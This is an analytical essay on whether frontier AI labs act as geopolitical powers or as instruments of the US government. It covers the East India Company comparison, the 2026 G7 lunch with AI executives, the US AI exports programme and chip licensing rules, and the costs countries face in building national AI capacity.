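Supporters and critics of the idea both cite the English East India Company. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. At first it asked Asian rulers for permission to trade, but it came to rule much of India before the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that both European and Asian states treated such companies as sovereign.

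The labs resemble the East India Company in some ways. They are private companies that negotiate with distant governments, and their home state gains influence from the deals, but its interests can diverge from theirs. LaForge (2025), in *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover*, argues that the East India Company made Britain richer while corrupting its politics, and that American dependence on technology firms similarly weakens democratic control of foreign policy. Atal and colleagues quote an older version of this worry from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who likened corporations to "worms in the entrails of a natural man".

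The comparison with the East India Company fails on territory. The Company governed land and its inhabitants. Stargate UAE stands on Emirati soil, a state-linked Emirati company pays for the buildings, and OpenAI has no authority over anyone outside the site. Some technology billionaires have territorial ambitions. Atal and colleagues describe a plan by Musk, who also owns the lab xAI, for a company town around SpaceX's site in Texas. But the labs' published agreements with foreign governments contain nothing of this kind.

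Unlike the East India Company, which could attack a ruler who refused its terms, the labs have no armies. A lab can only withdraw its product or take its investment elsewhere. The company also collected taxes, in Bengal from 1765 under a formal grant from the Mughal emperor, and peasants there could not opt out. A lab charges customers who have agreed to pay, although taxpayers may have no say when the customer is their government.

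The most instructive difference between AI labs and the East India Company is the company's charter, which gave it exclusive rights. Later charters let it make war and peace. A lab needs only ordinary incorporation, which makes it a legal person that can sign contracts and defend itself in court. An American export licence permits particular sales but delegates no public authority. OpenAI's place in the US Commerce Department's export programme may be the nearest thing to a charter, but it gives OpenAI no monopoly.

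Bremmer thinks the comparison understates the companies' power. He argues that the old companies worked in physical space and through governments, while technology firms design the space in which they operate. LaForge adds that eighteenth-century Britons could have lived without tea, but modern life would collapse without the servers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. LaForge's point is more convincing for cloud computing than for frontier models, because when Anthropic disabled its two newest models worldwide in June 2026, its customers could still turn to older models or to rivals.

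### Four ways to gain or lose power

In his early argument, Bremmer presents companies and states mainly as rivals. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object that each can also strengthen the other. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does. Either side can increase or reduce the other's power, which gives four modes. Each mode can work through politics, economics or technology. The table pairs some of Singh and Reuel's mechanisms with examples from the labs' deals.

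| Mode | Mechanisms in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens company | Subsidies, looser rules, help in foreign markets, priority for chips and energy | Washington clears advanced chips for Abu Dhabi |
| State weakens company | Fines, audits, export controls, limits on compute | Washington restricts Anthropic's newest models |
| Company strengthens state | Better public services, surveillance, economic growth | OpenAI's models help Abu Dhabi check permits |
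| Company weakens state | Threats to relocate, lobbying, closed models that officials can't inspect | OpenAI halts Stargate UK and cites regulation |

Singh and Reuel's example of a state strengthening companies is Stargate in the United States. President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after taking office in January 2025. Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion by 2029, was announced the same month. Singh and Reuel attribute this money to the US Department of Energy at one point, but elsewhere they correctly describe the investment as led by the private sector. Trump mainly contributed political support and lighter regulation. One of the partners was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, so OpenAI had the support of two states before it signed any agreement under OpenAI for Countries.

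The framework helps show that one deal can have several effects at once. Stargate UAE strengthens OpenAI, gives the Emirati government access to advanced technology and extends American influence. But Singh and Reuel offer no way to measure these effects, so their framework can't show who gains most. They also acknowledge that the effects may change over time. A government may become more capable with a company's help and later find that it can't manage without the company. Their cases come mainly from the United States, China and the EU, and they name the UAE among the countries that future studies should examine.

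### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders had a working lunch with AI executives in Évian, France. Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026) reported that the heads of the largest labs had never before sat formally at the table with leaders of the main economies. President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Macron, the host, sat between Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of Salesforce.

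Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman also held bilateral meetings with many of the leaders, who repeatedly told him they wanted the companies as dependable partners. He, Amodei and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posed with Macron in front of the French flag, in the chair normally given to a visiting president or prime minister. Axios concluded that the companies were "now the equivalent of nation-states".

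The seating plan is weak evidence that labs are powers in their own right. The guests included Salesforce, a business software company that few people would call a geopolitical power. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also lists Synthesia, a British AI company, and several other small labs. Macron had his own reasons for the invitations, since he wants France to become a centre for AI.

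The executives' remarks are better evidence, though some support the view and others count against it. Reporters couldn't attend the lunch, but Axios confirmed some of what was said. Altman called for an international forum to set standards for testing, and Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". These proposals concern how governments should organise themselves, which goes well beyond selling software. Yet Altman also told the leaders, "No single lab should be making the decisions", and described OpenAI as an American company that American law would govern.

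OpenAI's Chris Lehane explicitly linked rules to access, saying that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). A government could take that as reassurance or as a condition of access. The United States would lead the process in either case.

Several leaders were at least as worried about the US government as about the labs. The US had issued its order against Anthropic's models only days earlier. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", Chan reported. At the summit, Carney argued for less dependence on a few providers and Macron criticised the American restrictions, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

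Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the lunch as a meeting between "sovereigns of geography" and "sovereigns of intelligence". The commentary calls the labs' proposal self-serving, because a single set of rules would spare them the cost of complying with many. It still advises the G7 to accept, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that don't comply. Under such a system, the labs would help write rules that governments enforce against them. Banks and airlines operate under similar arrangements and are not considered sovereign.

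### Technology ambassadors

Some states also send diplomats to the companies. Denmark created the first technology ambassador post in 2017 and based it in Silicon Valley. Dozens of countries now have diplomatic missions there, according to LaForge. A small country has good reason for such a mission, since a product decision in California may affect its citizens more than many decisions by foreign governments do.

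Counting missions overstates the change, however. Many countries had consulates in the San Francisco area long before anyone spoke of technology ambassadors, and those consulates also issue passports and promote exports. In law, a diplomat represents one state to another. A foreign consulate in California needs the consent of the US government, which Google or OpenAI can neither grant nor withdraw. Giving an envoy the title of ambassador shows that a government takes the companies seriously, but it doesn't give the companies diplomatic standing.

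### What governments can take back

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, rejected Bremmer's thesis in 2022 in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*. He argues that companies keep their freedom only until a government decides to limit it. China's government asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American firm. The United States restricted chip exports to China, even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Shortly after buying Twitter, Musk offered no resistance when an EU commissioner reminded him of his legal duties. Drezner concludes that capital depends on the state at least as much as the state depends on capital.

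Some of his evidence now looks weak. He cited Meta's collapsing share price as a sign that corporate power doesn't last, but less than four years later Meta had a seat at Évian. His main argument applies even better to frontier labs than to social networks, because a lab needs enormous amounts of electricity and chips whose export Washington controls, and its data centres are easy to find.

Bremmer accepts much of this. He acknowledged in 2021 that servers and staff are in places where states can enforce their laws, though he doubted that every state would be able or willing to act. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he goes further and argues that AI and other frontier technologies can't grow without state support. He now fears a fusion of corporate and state power in the United States, where technology leaders try to capture the government instead of escaping it. He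 still sees the companies as powerful, but much of their power now comes through the US government.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which side has more power. They disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Segal reports that the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran at the same time. The government could punish the company but evidently still found its model useful.

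Drezner's reply is strongest for the United States, China and, to a lesser extent, the EU. Rwanda has no comparable power over Anthropic. It can regulate what happens on its own territory or refuse to buy, but it can't make the company continue a service or build a data centre. A lab may therefore have considerable power in its dealings with Rwanda even if it is subordinate to the US government.

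### Ordinary multinationals

A more deflating reply is that the labs are ordinary exporters that use the language of diplomacy. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, a sceptical response to Bremmer, quotes his claim that technology companies "maintain foreign relations", which is also true of oil companies. LaForge himself mentions United Fruit and ExxonMobil as companies that influenced American foreign policy, and Drezner notes that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew attention to the power of multinationals half a century ago. He writes that decades of subsequent research showed that this power had not transformed world politics.

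Much of the labs' activity looks like ordinary business when described without diplomatic language. Malta's national partnership gives citizens a subscription that normally costs money, and the credits and training that Anthropic offers Rwanda resemble a generous free trial. George Osborne's warnings about countries falling behind sound like a salesman urging customers to buy soon, and arms manufacturers also hire former ministers like him.

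This explains OpenAI for Countries rather well. It explains Anthropic's handling of Mythos less well, because a normal exporter would have sold the product to the governments asking for it. Manufacturers of dangerous goods also turn customers away, but they usually do so under government rules, while Anthropic was largely writing its own rules in April 2026.

### Applying the four-part test

The labs meet the first criterion, which is negotiating with governments as a counterpart. Singapore had to discuss with Anthropic how quickly the company would disclose incidents, and OpenAI discussed with the G7 how common standards might secure access to its models. These are public matters on which governments could not simply dictate terms. The discussions are stronger evidence than the technology ambassadors and the photographs from Évian, which prove little.

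Frontier labs only partly meet the criterion of withholding something that governments need. Smaller states could not make Anthropic share Mythos, but rivals and Washington have since limited the company's power.

The argument does not yet show that the labs have a foreign policy of their own. Musk's refusal over Crimea is the right kind of evidence, because he acted against his home government's wishes. The labs' dealings with foreign governments offer no equally clear case. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is in line with what Washington favours. At Évian, the heads of all three leading American labs wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, which is also close to American policy.

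The case is weakest on making rules that others must follow. The platforms Lehdonvirta describes impose rules on merchants who have nowhere else to sell, but most governments can still choose among labs. The standards body that Altman and Hassabis wanted was only a proposal in June 2026. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) recommended giving major technology firms a formal role in making the rules for AI. If governments did that and gave the labs a vote, the labs would come much closer to meeting this criterion, but their new power would come from the governments.

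## The view that labs are instruments of their home state

OpenAI made its first offer to foreign governments "in coordination with the US government", and Sam Altman told the G7 leaders that American law would govern his company. Those who see the labs as instruments of their home government believe these statements. The closest parallel is the arms trade. An American manufacturer profits from selling a fighter jet, but the US government approves the sale and often promotes it. The buyer then needs American parts and training for decades.

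The US government has two main ways to direct the trade in AI. It can block a foreign data centre by refusing to license the chips, and it can help a company win customers by giving it diplomatic support and access to credit. It used both on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI products it will promote abroad and released a rule on who may use American chips in foreign data centres.

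### The export programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. One of its aims is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", as quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. The department launched the programme on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Abrams in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

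Companies could not apply until the following spring, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. In March, for example, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) promised a call for two types of consortium: standing teams with a complete package and teams formed for a single deal. But the formal notice, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, invited only the standing teams.

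Applicants had from 1 April to 30 June 2026 to submit proposals. Each proposal had to describe the members, package, target markets and business model, list any federal support the companies wanted, and explain how the exports would advance American interests, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026). Officials checked that each proposal was complete, then consulted the departments of State, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Energy, and the White House science office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the final decision.

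The department received 78 applications, according to its July statement, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). By the time it announced the results in November, it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", but the packages have the same five layers as before, and the new name does not mean that they contain a superintelligent model. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the 33 successful consortia are the first group, so some of the other 45 applications may still succeed. Only 19 companies lead the consortia, because several lead more than one, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). These companies include OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce,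 Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

The route for single deals opened on 30 November. A team on this route has to supply only the layers its deal requires. It gets the same kinds of government support as the standing teams, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report.

### Inside a full-stack package

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* describes five layers that a full-stack export package has to cover. The hardware layer includes chips, servers, and the data centre's cooling and networking. Above it are tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling data, then AI models, then security measures that protect the models, data and equipment. The top layer contains applications for specific jobs, for example in a hospital or a school.

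The business software company Salesforce uses its own cloud system in its consortium's package, and its subsidiary Informatica manages the data. The customer's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, run on models from Salesforce or other companies, Stan reported. A frontier lab can therefore take part by supplying models for a package that another company leads.

The company that leads a consortium, called its anchor member, submits the proposal and acts as the government's single point of contact. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no foreign parent, and it should have experience selling abroad. Other members can be foreign, unless they come from China or have Chinese owners, and a company may belong to several consortia, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*.

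The department also set rules on where the technology comes from. It presumes that the hardware meets the requirement if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That could be difficult for a package built around expensive chips from Taiwan, though a consortium that falls short can presumably still argue that its hardware qualifies. For the model layer, the company that owns the model, or adapts an open one, must be at least 51 per cent American in ownership and control. France's Mistral could not supply its own model, but an American company that adapted one of Mistral's open models apparently could supply the adapted version. The rules exclude Chinese technology from every important layer.

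These rules are good evidence that companies carry out American policy. Some Chinese models are capable and free to download, so a company that cared only about profit might well use one, but it must give up that option to get the government's support.

### What designation is worth

American commercial officers will offer foreign buyers a list of approved packages, which the department calls a menu. The department's export service works in about 80 foreign markets, so it can offer even a large company contacts it may lack. The department is also setting up a National SI Center as the main national gateway for these exports, but designation leaves the most important steps to others.

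| Form of support | What the consortium gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Priority handling of its export applications | The licence |
| Finance | Priority referral to federal lenders | A lender's approval |
| Advocacy | A place on the menu and introductions to foreign officials | A willing buyer and a signed contract |

In its call for proposals, the department promised only that a package "may receive one or more" of these benefits. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection is not an export contract. A consortium has to find its own customer and bear its own losses. In many large arms sales, by contrast, the US government itself signs the contract with the foreign buyer. American companies outside the programme can still export and use the department's ordinary services.

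Faster licensing may be the most valuable benefit. Mondaq's guide to the call for proposals mentions reports of a large backlog of licence applications and of many staff leaving the department. When a government takes months to answer applications, exporters have a strong reason to seek its favour, whether or not the delay is intentional.

### Licences for foreign data centres

The licensing power extends well beyond the programme. American law covers Nvidia's advanced chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them, because an American company designs them and the factory depends on American technology. The law still applies after delivery, so the first buyer may need permission to send the chips to another country or to transfer them to another company in the same country.

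In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to turn this power into a worldwide system with the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere except to the United States' closest allies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 of these allies, including Australia and the United Kingdom. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could get nothing. Most of the rest, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, faced a national limit on computing power. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares this to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. A company that passed American security checks could import more than six times its country's limit, which gave local companies a strong reason to adopt American security standards.

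The Trump administration announced in May 2025, the same month it agreed its framework with the UAE, that it would not enforce the rule. This did not necessarily reduce American control over foreign data centres. Without a published limit, the Emiratis did not know what they could count on and had to negotiate each step.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its export control on model weights. It keeps existing licence requirements for around 40 countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The US government considers these five more likely than most to let chips reach China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. Other law firms' summaries list only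 the first five countries.

American companies are exempt in those five countries but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can bring chips to Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The rule therefore favours American-run data centres, even though its purpose is to keep computing power from China.

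The larger change concerns data centres' customers. Until now, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in a third country. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will give Chinese companies, or those of other embargoed countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With their cooling, that many chips use roughly one megawatt of electricity. A site the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, at 200 megawatts, could exceed the limit by renting less than one per cent of its capacity to such companies.

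An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among connected sites or selling through an intermediary. It must check who owns its customers, and if it can't or won't pass on enough information, the law presumes that the chip supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already in place, so an operator that later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

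The rule could also limit the labs' freedom to choose customers. OpenAI and Google have supplied the Singapore-registered arms of Chinese companies, which Anthropic refuses to do. According to Holland & Knight, the rule extends to a data centre that rents capacity to a non-Chinese company which then provides models to a Chinese one. If OpenAI or Google serves such customers from a large foreign site, the supplier of the site's chips may now need a licence, in which case American officials would decide a question that had been left to company policy.

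### Pax Silica

The United States also makes agreements with other governments about the AI supply chain. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the official who had called G42's monitoring system voluntary. The partnership covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and models. Its members aim to protect sensitive technology and depend less on any single supplier, in practice mostly China. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February.

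Pax Silica rests on a non-binding political declaration and complements the other two policies. The export programme finds buyers for finished American packages, licences keep the chips from rivals, and Pax Silica is meant to secure the materials, factories and capital needed to produce them. Its signatories are governments rather than labs. In the UAE, too, the two governments' framework came before OpenAI's project, which supports the view that labs work within American policy instead of making their own.

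Membership in Pax Silica doesn't protect a country from American controls, however. Singapore is a member but is now on the list of places that need chip licences. Israel is also a member, but Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and, according to Holland & Knight, face immediate disruption unless they already have another form of approval.

### Companies that steer the state

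On 15 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A national champion is a company that a government supports as its country's leading competitor in an industry. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes benefits that match those of the export programme, so the Journal may have learned early of the next day's announcement. But that announcement named only 19 anchor companies, and Stan wrote three days later that the champions were still to come.

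Governments usually create national champions to serve a national purpose, but the champions may then persuade the government that whatever helps them also helps the country. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, made a related criticism while applications were still open. They wanted the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A company that would have made the same sale without help would be using the state, because it would gain free advocacy and a faster licence while the government changed nothing abroad.

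The dates give this criticism some support. OpenAI offered its partnerships to foreign governments eleven weeks before Trump signed the executive order, and Stargate UAE also predates it. In March 2025 OpenAI had urged the White House to promote exports of American AI as part of its foreign policy, so the company helped argue for the policy that now supports it. Its memorandum with Chile came one day after the Commerce Department published its list, so the parties had almost certainly negotiated it before the list appeared.

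The programme also lets companies choose their partners and target markets and tell the government what help they want. In March the department said that teams for single deals would respond to an opportunity "identified by the Program". It later said only that the opportunity must be specific and identified, without saying by whom. If companies find the deals and officials then support them, the government has little influence over which countries American AI reaches.

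But the department addressed the problem in its selection rules. Applicants had to name their foreign competitors in each market and explain why American interests were at stake. A proposal had a stronger case if American involvement could influence a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, which is close to asking whether the government's help would make a difference. However, applicants supply the argument themselves and have a strong incentive to find a Chinese rival. The first consortia have had their status for only a few weeks, so there is no record yet of sales they won because of it.

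The record on chips is more mixed. Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the diffusion rule in January 2025, and the administration abandoned it four months later. Anthropic had supported the rule, so this was not a victory for the whole industry. The November 2026 rule then went against the commercial interests of companies that sell chips to Asian data centres. The Commerce Department, which promotes AI exports, had to issue that rule, but its export control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

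The home state therefore consists of several actors with different policies. A lab that serves the Commerce Department's aims can be in open conflict with the military. Anthropic, for example, was on the reported list of national champions months after its clash with the Pentagon.

A stronger objection is that the US government can stop the labs more easily than it can direct them. OpenAI halted Stargate UK even though the British and American governments had agreed to promote exports of American AI. If the company were simply carrying out American policy, it would probably have built the site anyway, or the government would have paid for it. American officials can keep chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but they depend on companies and investors to want to build one.

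The view that labs are instruments of their home state fits infrastructure deals better than access deals. Infrastructure deals depend on American chips, while a lab can choose the country for an access deal for its own commercial reasons.

### How China differs

The Chinese state and its companies spread AI differently from their American counterparts. China's closest equivalent to a full-stack exporter is Huawei, which makes chips, network equipment and cloud systems and has expanded in Europe and Latin America, as Hindustan Times reports. The Chinese government presents AI as a matter of development and equal access. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, which China wants to host in Shanghai. The developers of China's best-known models had no comparable diplomatic role.

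DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign ministry can download them and run them on its own computers without meeting anyone from the company or the Chinese government. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen without needing a minister to sign a memorandum.

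Open weights give the Chinese government less direct control than the US government has over a hosted model. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy running in Singapore. China may still gain influence if engineers abroad become used to Chinese models and later buy Chinese cloud services. The models may also reproduce Chinese censorship on some political subjects, though a user with the weights can try to train it out. At home, the Chinese state has great power over these companies through licensing, security law and the Communist Party, and can order them not to release new models.

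Chinese companies sometimes work more like OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that Zhipu, a Beijing lab, was offering governments in Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own AI systems. OpenAI competes for the same customers, so its claim should be treated with some caution. Hardware is harder for China to export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, but her ministry withdrew the statement the next day. Shortly before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could breach American export controls. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the withdrawal, but American law can create legal risk even for buyers of Chinese chips.

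Some American labs publish model weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and a government that downloaded them can keep running them regardless of what the company or the US government later decides. They were less capable than OpenAI's best hosted models, so a country that wants frontier models still has to deal with the company, which is subject to American law.

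## The view that deals build national capacity

A country that wants a frontier model has to buy access or train a model itself. The labs, and many of the governments that sign with them, argue that buying is better because it frees money for data centres, training and public services. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the forum in Malaysia in 2025 that "infrastructure is destiny", as Schwartz reported. OpenAI had claimed that month that data centres in partner countries would build new local industries and make it easier to adapt AI to each country's needs. The labs have a commercial interest in this argument, but researchers without one also accept its premise that few states can afford to compete at the frontier.

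### The cost of going alone

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey cite projections that a single frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027. They took the range from a consultancy and from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

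The lower end of the range has better support. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, whose data run to July 2026, the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have therefore roughly doubled each year. Even if they grew 2.4 times a year, they would only about triple between July 2026 and late 2027. A record of $350 million in July 2026 would then pass $1 billion, but reaching $3 billion would require a July 2026 record above $900 million. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a faster trend of 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would make the upper end more plausible.

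India approved its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 103.7 billion rupees). That is $1.12 billion at 92.50 rupees to the dollar, the rate in Mint's *Rupee gives up 8-month high* (1 December 2026). The table uses the same rate to convert the main items in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The last row gives actual spending in the first year, the revised estimate for the second and the budget for the third.

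| IndiaAI Mission | Crore rupees | US dollars | Share of a $1bn model | Share of a $3bn model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, five years | 10,372 | $1.12bn | 112% | 37% |
| Compute | 4,563 | $493m | 49% | 16% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | $213m | 21% | 7% |
| First three years, all items | 1,819 | $197m | 20% | 7% |

If India used the budget to pay for one model, it would have about $120 million left at the low estimate. At the high estimate, the budget would cover little more than a third of the model. If the trend continued, a new frontier model would cost 2.4 times as much a year later.

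These estimates also leave out most of the cost of developing a model. They count the wear on the chips during the final training run, but a lab must first obtain the chips, and a cluster of 100,000 costs three to five billion dollars, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The lab must also pay for experiments that fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs for released models. At that ratio, a lab that spends a billion dollars on a final run would spend ten billion on computing in total. But the estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the cost.

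The labs' current spending is much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of India's five-year budget in about ten days.

### Why buying can be rational

A lab spreads the cost of a model over customers around the world, while a national model may have users in only one country. Models also lose value quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a government could match today's model with an eighth of the compute. The frontier would have advanced by then, but a ministry satisfied with today's performance would have saved most of the money. It can therefore make sense to rent the best models while they are new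 and build or download equivalents later.

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) model the choice mathematically. Both work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. Their planner divides a fixed budget among data, compute, models and "norms", which include local languages and values. Each extra dollar spent on one of these brings less control than the dollar before. The planner should therefore split the budget so that the last dollar spent in each area adds the same amount of control.

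The planner also chooses how open the country should be to foreign technology, on a scale from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1 (full integration). Openness brings benefits that gradually level off and risks that rise in a straight line. Setting the extra benefit equal to the extra risk gives the best level of openness, O*:

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the country puts on sovereignty, g the size of the benefits, k how quickly they level off, p the exposure that comes with openness and λ the country's sensitivity to risk. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the planner chooses 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. When Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave other countries reason to raise their estimate of p. In this model they should then become less open, though not necessarily self-sufficient.

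The formula can't show that any actual country should buy, because nobody has measured these quantities. Its assumptions also favour a compromise from the start, since if benefits level off while risks keep growing, the two will often balance at an intermediate level. But it does show that a government can value sovereignty highly and still buy foreign technology.

### What host governments say

Indian officials describe their policy in similar terms. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* (October 2026) that "there has to be a judicious mix". He said India was an open country and was combining several measures to preserve its "overall strategic autonomy". He also warned that proprietary models could send Indian data abroad and learn from it. Where that is a concern, India is turning to models with public weights,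 which it can run at home.

His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gives a social reason. In October he said of AI, "Every class in society should benefit from it." In November he said India aimed to lead the world in AI applications, especially in farming, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. All eleven references to AI in the February 2026 budget speech also concerned practical uses, as Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) points out.

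India also wants foreign and private capital to pay for most of its data centres, and the same budget cut taxes on them. Vaishnaw has claimed $70 billion of investment in computing infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0*. That is more than sixty times the mission's budget, so nearly all of it must come from elsewhere.

In the UAE, the clearest statement of this view comes from Kiril Evtimov of the company G42. When he recommended open-source models for some government services, he said, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," and added, "It's always about balance." Japan sought access to Mythos for a more urgent reason, its cyber defence.

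### Five kinds of capacity

Supporters of the deals use "capacity" to mean several things, most visibly electricity and computing sites. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one American data centre of about 1.1 gigawatts at $35 billion, some thirty times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Few governments could pay for such a site alone, but a country with spare electricity can offer it to foreign investors, as Kenya is doing with its geothermal energy. Grid connections and buildings remain useful if a tenant leaves, though the chips lose value within years.

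Hosting AI infrastructure in a country doesn't guarantee that it will be used locally. Financial Express cites a Rhodium Group analysis that found Indian companies send most of their AI work abroad through global cloud services. The newspaper also quotes a finding that nearly 80 per cent of the country's subsidised AI chips are unused. If so, India's immediate shortage is of people and companies that can use the chips.

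Skilled people are harder for a supplier to take away. Some deals, including Chile's, promise workshops for civil servants, and India has set aside about $95 million for skills. But learning to use a chatbot is very different from learning to train a model. Epoch AI found that research staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and no published deal promises to create such a workforce. Training officials to test, adapt and run models is a more realistic aim.

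Better public services, such as Abu Dhabi's permit checks and Estonia's school programme, can come sooner because they need neither a data centre nor a research laboratory. But moving from a demonstration to daily use is difficult. By the government's own count, IndiaAI projects had produced 62 prototypes and put 20 systems into use across the public sector.

Local companies need customers, capital and affordable computing. The Indian government rents out chips at 65 rupees an hour, about 70 cents, and by August 2026 it had subsidised computing for 237 projects. Capital is scarcer than computing. India's AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion last year, 0.6 per cent of global private equity and venture funds. The national start-up fund in OpenAI's original offer would address this shortage directly, while credits for OpenAI's models would mostly cut start-ups' costs.

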